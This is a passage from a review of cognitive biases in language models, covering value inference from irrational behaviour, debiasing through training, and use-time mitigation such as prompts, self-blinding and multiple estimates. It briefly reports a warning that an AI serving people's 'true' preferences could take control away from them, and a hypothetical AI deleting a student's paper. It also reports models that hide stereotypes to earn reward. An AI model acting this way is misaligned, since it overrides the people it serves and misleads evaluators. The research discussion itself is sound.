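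Our cognitive limits affect how we solve a Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as completing one side. A computer with a huge table of solutions can always solve it in 20 moves or fewer, without intermediate goals. Griffiths concludes that AI systems without our limits may lack traits we associate with intelligence. By the same reasoning, their best shortcuts should differ from ours, except where their limits are similar, as in Griffiths's example of a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

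Some evidence suggests that models reason differently from people. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models and a group of people 11 tasks about an effect with two possible causes. Most of the models reasoned in a more rule-like way than the people did. GPT-4's tendency to decode a cipher into common words also has no obvious human counterpart, though it is consistent with having learned to predict text.

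But language models also learn from people, so they can copy a human shortcut without having the limit that made it worth taking. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, which suggests that an apparent bias is more likely to be a rational response to the problem if people and language models both show it, because the two work very differently. The shared bias would be good evidence of this if the models had developed it independently, but they may have learned it from people.

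There is a difficulty with Thorstad's rule that a response is biased in a model only if it would be biased in a person. A person in a hurry may be right to stop after three steps, but that doesn't justify the same answer from a machine that could easily take seven.

Judging models by human behaviour can also underrate their competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf, 2026) warns against dismissing a model's method as incompetent just because people would use a different one. For example, solving a problem without intermediate goals is not a mistake.

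### Should designers add human biases?

Some researchers have proposed giving machines human biases on purpose. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) want to keep an AGI at or below human ability so that people don't lose control of it. They would limit its memory and processing speed, and they suggest that designers may also need to copy some cognitive biases. Game designers similarly make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to warn the player.

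Their limits now look impractical. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12. Two years later OpenAI released GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters need many times that much space. Adding biases also seems a poor way to make a system safe. Anchoring would make an AGI's judgements worse and let people manipulate it with irrelevant numbers, but it would not make it slower or easier to switch off.

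Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, propose copying human biases to make machines more accurate. They draw on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose group found that simple rules sometimes predict better than complex methods that use more information. The usual explanation is a formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Here bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another. Suppose a simple forecasting rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a complex one has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 5 for the simple rule and 9 for the complex one. With nine times as much data, the variances would typically fall to about 0.1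 and 1, so the simple rule's error would be about 4.1 and the complex rule's about 1.

A bias therefore helps most when data are scarce or when conditions change so fast that old data are of little use. Fabi and Hagendorff accept that a system with plenty of computing power and a stable, well-defined task would probably not benefit. Their argument supports simple models well, but human biases much less. A rule such as "next week will be like this week" can make forecasts steadier, whereas anchoring on a random number makes them vary with that number. Each human bias would need its own evidence, and Fabi and Hagendorff describe their ideas as tentative.

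Talboy and Fuller reject the proposal, arguing that ignoring base rates in medicine can lead to wrong diagnoses and harmful, unnecessary treatment. They treat the proposal mainly as a way to speed up decisions, whereas Fabi and Hagendorff consider accuracy more important than speed. The objection still applies to adding base-rate neglect, because if doctors know how common a disease is, a program can use that figure with almost no extra computation, and ignoring it has no benefit.

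### Telling errors from values

Designers face the same problem in reverse if they want an AI to learn people's values from their behavior. People make mistakes, so the AI has to work out which actions reflect their values and which are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the AI can't do this by observation alone.

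They explain behaviour with two parts. A reward function R says how much a person values each outcome, and a planner p turns those values into actions. The planner contains all the person's reasoning errors, and the person's behaviour is p(R). For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

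Someone who loves wine and is fairly good at getting what they want behaves exactly like someone who hates wine and is fairly good at getting what they don't want. An AI could not tell which description is right, even with a complete record of what the person would do in every situation.

Many other pairs fit. In a 2004 experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. The natural explanation is that anchoring distorted their judgement, but an AI could equally conclude that people with high numbers value wine more and made no mistake. In the extreme case, it could decide that people want to do exactly what they do and never make errors.

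Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Putting a minus sign in front of p and R adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. "People want whatever they do" is probably simpler than either. It requires only a description of the behaviour and one short rule, while the sensible explanation also has to include the size of every error, such as why anchoring is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last point but do not prove it.

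A wrong guess about the person's reward function could lead to a large loss. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money, and judge from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he has a stronger one. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to match the bet. Looking inside Alice's mind might help, because it could show whether she relied on the cards, which would suggest that she wants money, or on Bob's manner, which would suggest that she wants to flatter him. But an observer would first have to know which signals in her brain represented the cards and which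 represented Bob.

People routinely manage to judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share normative assumptions that we can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. An AI would also need such assumptions to judge people's motives.

### Ways around the result

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, points out that when two scientific theories make exactly the same predictions, scientists can use either one for prediction. But an AI that acts on people's behalf needs the right reward function, because it uses that function to decide what to do. R and −R predict the same human behaviour but would lead the AI to do opposite things.

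A practical reply is to add a few modest assumptions and see whether they are enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that assumes people are rational apart from random mistakes can't tell that the student underestimated the work. An AI that assumes the wrong bias could do worse. If it thinks people overvalue the present, it might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

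Shah and colleagues therefore had a program learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this alone doesn't rule out the opposite pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the program is given what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that learned it planned so inaccurately that this lowered performance far more than the learning raised it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers should combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

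An AI with an accurate model of someone's bias can sometimes learn more about their preferences than it could if they were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the AI can infer which one it is.

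On the resource-rational view, most biases are the best use of limited resources. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that an AI could therefore infer people's values by assuming that they are rational within their limits, because this would be extremely difficult in practice and would treat what evolution selected for as our own goals. The assumption is also itself normative. Thorstad makes a similar one when looking for a reading of the Wason task on which Chinchilla's answer makes sense.

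Unlike the grid experiments, language models have access to what people write about their own mistakes. When a student writes "I thought I had plenty of time", the reader can be fairly sure which explanation is right. Taking such a statement at face value is still an assumption, because writing is behaviour too, but few people would object to it. These statements help less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

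An AI that knew a person's values would still not know when to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI designed only to satisfy a person's true preferences would have a reason to take control away from them if they pursued those preferences badly. Their formalism does not account for the value of making one's own decisions.

Developers who train models on human ratings can't always tell whether the raters made a mistake or expressed a preference. Suppose raters favour answers that recommend a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. They may have misjudged the gamble, or they may prefer to be sure of the money. Training the model to recommend the gamble because its average payoff is higher ($3,200) would correct a misjudgement, but the model would then give bad advice to someone who needs $3,000 for the rent.

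## Correcting biases through training

Developers can try to correct a bias by changing the text a model learns from, training it to follow a better rule of inference, or training it on corrected answers. Most of this work deals with social stereotypes, which are much easier to find in text than errors such as anchoring. A program can search for sentences about women, but no list of words can identify the sentences in which a writer's estimate stayed too close to an irrelevant number.

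### Rebalancing the text

The best-known way to change the training text is counterfactual data augmentation, which *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) applied to gender. A program copies each sentence that contains a gendered word, swaps the word for its opposite-gender counterpart and adds the copy to the training text. For example, if the text contains "The nurse said she was tired", the program adds "The nurse said he was tired". Each occupation then appears equally often with male and female words.

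Leaving out the original sentences can reverse the bias. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) gave existing models extra training on the gender-swapped sentences alone. This changed the models more than training new ones on both versions, but it sometimes made them link professions with the opposite sex from the one in the original text. Suppose 90% of the sentences about nurses say "she". The share is 50% across both versions but only 10% in the swapped sentences, so a model influenced too strongly by the extra training will associate nurses with men.

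Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested the method from the start of pretraining. Because retraining even BERT, an early and fairly simple language model, takes more than 500 hours of processor time, they used a small model that needs about 30. It learns from 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Male words were twice as common as female ones in the text. Adding the swapped sentences made the text 59% longer, so they also trained a comparison model on the original text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated.

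The model trained on the swapped sentences learned some features of language more slowly, but it ended up performing almost as well as one trained on the original text, and its bias stopped growing. Repeating random sentences caused the same drop in performance but reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from balancing the text rather than lengthening it.

Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. An unbiased model should score 50%. They measured performance with tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. None of these tests measures the model's estimate of what share of nurses are women, so they can't show whether the model learned a false base rate from the swapped text.

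Cleaning the data for fine-tuning seems to achieve less. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, filtered stereotypes out of a dataset and balanced how often it mentioned different groups. The data improved as intended, but models of up to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on it did not consistently do better on bias tests. This fits the evidence that pretraining shapes a model's biases more than fine-tuning data do. Görge and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on any text can change a bias score, so if researchers compare a model only with the version before fine-tuning, they may attribute to the cleaning an effect that uncleaned text would also have had.

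Swapping words can also produce nonsense, such as a man who gives birth. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) warns that swapped text may match the real world poorly and make a model worse at language. The paper's method uses a large model to write more natural context for the swapped sentences, then removes those that the smaller model being trained rates as doubtful. It reports less gender bias with no loss of language ability. But natural sentences can still misrepresent the world as a whole, for example by implying that half of all nurses are men.

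### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

Rebalancing changes what a model treats as common, but it doesn't teach the model to combine a base rate with evidence. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a later version of the belief-bias study by Dasgupta and colleagues, suggests that models may need something like formal education to reason consistently. People with more schooling reason more logically on average, though this may be partly because good reasoners stay in school longer.

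Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach language models to apply Bayes' rule. In their task, a model acts as a travel agent for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user wanted. The user never states preferences, so the model has to infer them from the user's choices.

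For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. In a simpler case, users might care only about price, only about speed or only about leaving early, with equal probability. A user then picks an expensive flight that is both the fastest and the earliest. Someone who cared only about price would not have chosen it, so the probability of that preference falls to zero and the other two rise to 50% each.

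The Bayesian Assistant chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved between rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People went from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always gave the correct answer. In the other, the examples came from the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. They tested the trained models on flights, and also on hotels and online shopping, which did not appear in the training examples:

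| Task | Original models | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Online shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

The figures are accuracy after the last round, and each range covers the three models. The skill carried over to new tasks, although models trained directly on shopping did better at that task.

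Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from correct answers. Suppose 100 training conversations start in the same way, and the user then wants the fastest flight in 60 of them and the earliest in 40. The correct answers differ, with nothing in the conversation to explain why, while the Bayesian Assistant recommends the fastest flight all 100 times. A model could eventually learn the 60–40 split from correct answers, so the main advantage of the guesses may be that the model learns a similar lesson from fewer examples.

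*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over its last. Its internal signals also represented the user's preferences more accurately. Copying these signals into the other version improved that version's performance, but did not close the gap. Training on guesses therefore appears to have improved both the model's beliefs about the user and how it used them.

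Results with 500 human users were less clear. The original models did well with real people from the first round but still didn't improve afterwards. Qiu and colleagues think this is because real people's preferences are easy to guess. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption failed with the simulated users because they were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, but it is a reasonable starting point for real travellers.

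The models trained on guesses improved with each round and beat the original models in at least some of the three families. Training on an artificial population can teach a model to update its beliefs, but it may also weaken an accurate belief the model started with. Using realistic frequencies in the training conversations might avoid this.

The researchers fine-tuned only models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. Their tests all involve recommendations, so the results do not show whether the same training would help a model ignore an anchor or a change of wording.

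### Five techniques from psychology

*Debias It Yourself* takes five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and turns each into a three-step procedure for a model. Its examples include these responses to the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders:

| Technique | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair, and replaces it with the view that leadership depends on skill, experience and judgement |
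| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Describes a leader who contradicts it, such as Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand |
| Individuation | Looks at the record of one person, such as Angela Merkel's 16 years as German chancellor |
| Perspective taking | Imagines being a woman whose colleagues call her emotional when she is assertive |
| Positive contact | Recalls working well with a woman who led a team under pressure |

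The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 67,500 pairs of biased statements and corrected responses. They gave the models the techniques through a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuning on 500 of the pairs, or guided revision, in which the model answers first and then applies the steps to its own answer. They tested three models on five bias tests and compared the results with eleven earlier methods.

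Most of the improvement came from guided revision, which takes extra computation for every answer. Revision alone and revision combined with fine-tuning were the top two methods on every model, while fine-tuning alone brought only modest gains. *Debias It Yourself* reports average bias as low as 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Bias here means the distance from an unbiased model's score (50% on StereoSet, for example). Some rival methods reduced bias as much but made the models far worse at reasoning, perhaps because they had taught the models to give vague answers or refuse.

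Training on gender alone also reduced other kinds of bias, such as religious or age bias. The paper reports the largest reduction as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another. If a model's bias score were 20, the first would lower it to about 17 and the second to about 5. The reduction is probably 14.8%, because the detailed results are percentages of the original bias.

All five techniques worked about equally well, even though positive contact asks a model to recall a meeting that never happened. This suggests that the shared routine of finding an assumption and replacing it matters more than the psychology behind each technique. The researchers also say they can't tell whether the models now process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. The reasoning tests rule out that the models score well simply by choosing at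 random, but these tests cover only common sense and school science.

### How a stereotype grows during reasoning

A model that reasons in steps can build on its own early mistake. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between two candidates for chief executive, a man named Alex described as "ambitious" and a woman named Taylor described as "supportive". They forced the model to begin its reasoning with the claim that the role requires dominance and therefore a man. An ordinary model then concluded that Alex was naturally more fit to lead and that Taylor would suit a secretarial role better.

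This happens because each step becomes part of the text the model continues. People usually follow a claim with reasons that support it, so a model that has learned to predict their writing will tend to do the same.

In 12% to 33% of these forced tests, the models wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", which Feng and colleagues count as a sign of reflection. Even then, they usually reached the biased conclusion. Biased reasoning also occurs without a forced start. On 1,000 questions from BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, the small open model Qwen3-8B made 89 errors, and 26 of them involved reasoning from a stereotype.

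Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of biased and corrected reasoning. The model learned both to reason without stereotypes and to repair a biased answer when prompted. A further stage penalised only the reasoning from the first biased step onwards, so the model could keep any sound reasoning before it. The model then trained on questions with no answers supplied, learning from its own corrections if they stayed the same over several rounds of revision.

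After training, errors on the 1,000 questions fell from 89 to 26. Errors involving a stereotype fell from 26 to 6, but other errors also fell, from 63 to 20. The training data included 10,000 BBQ questions, so the model had probably become better at the test in general. On other bias tests, the score rose from 52.2 to 65.8 on a test about credit, but only from 68.8 to 71.2 on CrowS-Pairs, and it fell slightly on another test.

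The clearest benefit of training was that Qwen3-8B could revise its answers for bias without making them worse overall. Before training, asking it to do so lowered its average score on eight tests, including mathematics and science, from 77.5 to 64.0. After training, the same request raised the average from 81.7 to 82.1.

The trained model answered that both candidates had merits. This avoids the stereotype, and it is fair when the only evidence about each candidate is one adjective. The same answer would be evasive if the employer had said that the job required ambition.

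### Associations that survive correction

A model can pass a test for bias and still retain the biased association. As Trhlik and colleagues recount, Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that methods for removing bias from a trained system often only hide it from simple tests. One such method finds the direction in a word embedding that separates male words from female ones, and subtracts it from every other word. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it may still be close to "receptionist" and "midwife", because these words appear in similar contexts. A program could use these neighbours to recover the link with women, much as it can infer race from a postcode in the Proxy Problem.

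Training a chatbot on its answers can easily stop it from stating a stereotype without removing the stereotype. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that appear unbiased when asked directly. Such a model might say that women are as suited to science as men, but still assign science to the men when it sorts a list of names and subjects. A model with no stereotype and a model that has learned not to state its stereotype give the same answer to a direct question, so they earn the same reward.

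Correction might even make the hidden bias worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that training models to behave well increased their implicit bias by making them less aware of race. If a model doesn't detect that race is relevant, nothing prompts it to check its answer for racial bias.

### When correction goes too far

In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see this as part of a wider failure by AI models to tell prejudice from legitimate distinctions between groups. They also report that Gemini recommended casting the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China, and that Claude wrongly said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

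Researchers reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 reward treating every group alike. To test whether models can recognize when groups should be treated differently, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question asks whether a shop that bans headwear could make a job applicant remove a baseball cap or a hijab. The two are not equivalent, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

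Wang and colleagues use two scores:

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of times the model correctly picks out a group, N is the number of questions that call for a distinction, and F is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. If A is 600, N is 1,000 and F is 200, the model scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness.

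GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on two popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences made them draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

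Wang and colleagues acknowledge that half of the question sets depend on values. One set is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit black management analysts, and a model that answers "no" may be taking one side of a political dispute. The questions about law and job statistics provide better evidence of overcorrection because they have factual answers.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value-based questions. They suggest that the models can recognise relevant differences but apply the easy rule of treating everyone the same instead of working out what fairness requires in each case. People also substitute easy questions for hard ones in this way. If this explanation is right, correcting one bias has produced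 a heuristic that causes other errors.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model first decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and only then answer the question. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method received a pair of worked examples from the same dataset. The score covers only questions where the groups should be treated differently, so it can't show whether the models also drew more false distinctions. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the models already had some ability to identify when differences mattered.

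### Why suppressing base rates overshoots

Overcorrection is a predictable result of how these methods work. Text predictors favour common answers, as McCoy and colleagues explained in their cipher study and its later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. This tendency leads a model to make a nurse in a story a woman, and also to say that a banana is yellow. Trhlik and colleagues found that better language models were more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across sixteen standard ones. We would expect this if both ability and bias come from learning frequencies, though it doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

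Suppose 90% of nurses are women, and developers train a model until half of the nurses in its stories are men. If the training reduces the odds by the same factor every time nurses come up, the model now calculates:

odds that a nurse is a woman = 1/9 × base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

With no other evidence, the model's odds that a nurse is a man are 1/9 × 9, or even, as the developers wanted. But the model will also give 50% when a user asks what share of nurses are really women, and its average squared error in predicting the sex of real nurses will rise from 0.09 to 0.25. The model will still be wrong when it has other evidence. If a nurse has a hobby that is three times as common among male nurses as among female nurses, the true chance that the nurse is a woman is 75%, but the model will put it at 25%.

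A model could in principle learn to ignore base rates when writing stories and use them when answering factual questions. But it has to learn this distinction from a finite set of training examples, which many rules can fit. If groups should be treated alike in every example, "never distinguish between groups" and "distinguish only when the facts or the law do" give the same answers. A learner that prefers simple rules will adopt the first because it is simpler, and will then apply it even where the facts do distinguish between groups, such as the ethnicity of Nazis or Chinese emperors.

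Training data that included both kinds of case would separate the two rules, as Wang and colleagues' question sets do for testing. Someone would have to decide which cases call for a distinction, and people will disagree about many of them.

Bayesian teaching can partly avoid this drawback, because a model that updates properly can let strong evidence about a person outweigh a base rate while retaining the base rate. But when nurses in stories have no other details, developers still have to choose whether they should be women as often as real nurses are, or only half of the time.

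## Correcting biases when a model is used

Most people who use GPT-6 or Claude can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, ask for several answers, or give part of the work to another program. With an open model, whose developer has published its weights, they can also edit its internal signals as it runs.

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long, and an anchoring test might mention a number half as large again:

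> A random number generator produced 4,275. Is the Danube longer or shorter than 4,275 kilometres? The number is random, so do not use it as a starting point. Write down what you know about the river's course, and then estimate its length.

The first two sentences of the prompt supply the anchor, and the rest is meant to counteract it. A tester would compare the model's answer to this prompt with its answer to one that asks only for the river's length.

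### Warnings and instructions

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, took two instructions from research on human crowdworkers and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was a warning, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias". With the other, the researchers asked the model to answer as it believed most people would. In most of the tests, the model chose the better of two texts, then chose again after the researchers had moved an irrelevant feature from one text to the other.

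The warning worked best against the bandwagon effect, the tendency to prefer whatever the majority prefers. The models compared each pair of texts twice, and were told once that 80% of people preferred the first text and once that 80% preferred the second. GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority both times for 52% of pairs. The warning cut this to 26%, while the instruction to answer like most people raised it to 96%. For GPT-4, the warning cut the rate from 21% to 14%. GPT-3.5's improvement may not reflect better judgement, because choosing at random would produce this result for 25% of pairs.

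The warning had almost no effect on order bias. Without it, GPT-4 chose whichever text came first for 6% of pairs and whichever came second for 9%. With it, the figures were 4% and 11%, so the total stayed at about 15%. A designer who writes such a warning also has to know in advance which bias to expect.

Instructions did no better in later tests. Models chose less rationally after reading Bini and colleagues' summary of human errors, and restating the anchor barely helped in Kraishan's study. Jhang cites Lou and Sun's finding that anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted despite both step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

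Instructions can also overcorrect a bias. In Jhang's hindsight experiment, telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to set the known outcome aside lowered its estimates by an average of 3.9 percentage points, which put them below the predictions it made without knowing the outcome.

### Hiding the irrelevant information

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares telling a model to ignore a fact with hiding that fact from it. Christian and Mazor adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Some versions of each decision gave the person's race and sex, and one left them out to show what the model would decide without knowing them. They measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the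 probability of "no".

Mentioning race and sex moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of "yes" from 50% to 98%. Telling the model to ignore this information increased the distance from the answers it gave without it to 4.64. Asking what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race and sex increased the distance to 9.24. Log-odds can make these changes look more important than they are, since a fall from 10 to 6 lowers the chance of "yes" only from 99.995% to 99.8%. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, but the instruction to ignore race and sex also made "yes" more likely overall.

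Christian and Mazor let the model query a copy of itself. The model removes the person's race and sex from the prompt, sends the rest to the copy in a new conversation, and receives the copy's answer before giving its own. When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer to a correctly edited prompt, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to those they gave when race and sex were omitted than they were without correction, and no significant difference between groups remained.

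The models were worse at using the copy without help. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 consulted the copy only 24% of the time, and a third of its requests still revealed the person's sex through pronouns. A designer can avoid both problems by having ordinary software edit every prompt. In the Danube example, the software would delete everything except the question about length, so no anchor would remain.

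The surest way to deal with an irrelevant fact is to hide it from the copy of the model that answers, but someone has to know that the fact is irrelevant. A manager's prompt might contain both last year's budget, which matters, and a stray figure that doesn't. The copy could also infer the hidden fact from other details, such as an applicant's race from a postcode.

### Asking for several estimates

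People can sometimes improve a guess by making another one later and averaging the two, because some of the errors cancel. Jhang's November 2026 study tested a version of this for language models. The model gives five estimates in one answer, with weights that add up to 1, and a program calculates the weighted average. In one example, gpt-6.1-sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher was a lorry driver and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.9%, compared with the 2% it gave when asked directly.

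This method may not help much, because a model writes each estimate after seeing the ones before it, so the errors are likely to be similar. Averaging five estimates would remove 80% of the random variation if their errors were independent, but only 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Averaging also can't remove a shift that all five share, such as a pull towards the same anchor.

The results varied between models. In the anchoring experiment, the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B was copying the anchor when it answered directly, and its answers were typically 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one. Asking for five estimates cut this ratio to 1.3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had almost ignored the anchor, but asking it for five estimates raised the ratio from 1.03 to 1.17.

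Jhang planned experiments on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and default options, and 45 formal tests remained after the trial runs. Eleven of these confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it was harmful. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b what had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved the model's answers about 10 points further from 100%. The same change moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer. It also nearly removed the overcorrection for hindsight in Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high-effort setting, from −4.0 points to +0.5. Jhang confirmed no effect of the method on conjunctions or default options.

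A follow-up experiment tested four models, including Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on two kinds of problem with calculable answers. One kind required combining a base rate with evidence. The other gave success rates for two groups, or the matching failure rates, and asked for the overall success rate. The table shows average errors in percentage points:

| What the prompt asked for | Base-rate error | Framing error | Gap between the two wordings |
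|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Written arithmetic, then an answer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for several estimates made the base-rate answers worse, and asking for weights as well made both kinds of answers worse than asking for estimates alone. When Jhang averaged the weighted answers with and without their weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

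The apparent benefit of weighted estimates for framing came mostly from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The error of the other three models rose by an average of 2.8 points. Written arithmetic was the best method for both kinds of problem, but it works only when the prompt contains the numbers needed to calculate the answer, so it can't be used for the Danube question.

Several estimates may be more useful when a question has a fixed set of answers. For questions with three possible answers, Jhang compared requiring the model's probabilities to add up to 100% with letting it give them without that constraint and rescaling them afterwards. Rescaling reduced the average error from 8.7 points to 7.4, but it didn't reliably increase how often the answer with the highest probability was correct.

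### Natural frequencies and calculation

Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people reason better about base rates when a problem gives counts, such as 15 of 100 cabs, instead of percentages. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. Suppose 1% of a factory's parts are faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. The conversion takes three steps:

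1. Imagine 10,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound.
2. The test flags 90 of the faulty parts and 990 of the sound ones.
3. Of the 1,080 flagged parts, 90 are faulty, which is 8.3%.

The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare 90 with 990.

Current models may not need percentages restated as counts when a problem is clearly laid out. In Jhang's tests, they were already so accurate with percentages that using counts out of 10,000 could improve their accuracy only slightly.

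Telling a model to use natural frequencies doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) added this instruction to a puzzle about a hidden card. Gemini started with 100 hypothetical scenarios but soon returned to percentages, and it reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle with Bayes' theorem and then again with 1,000 hypothetical cases. This is one puzzle and two models, but it suggests that designers should convert the numbers to frequencies themselves instead of relying on the model to do it.

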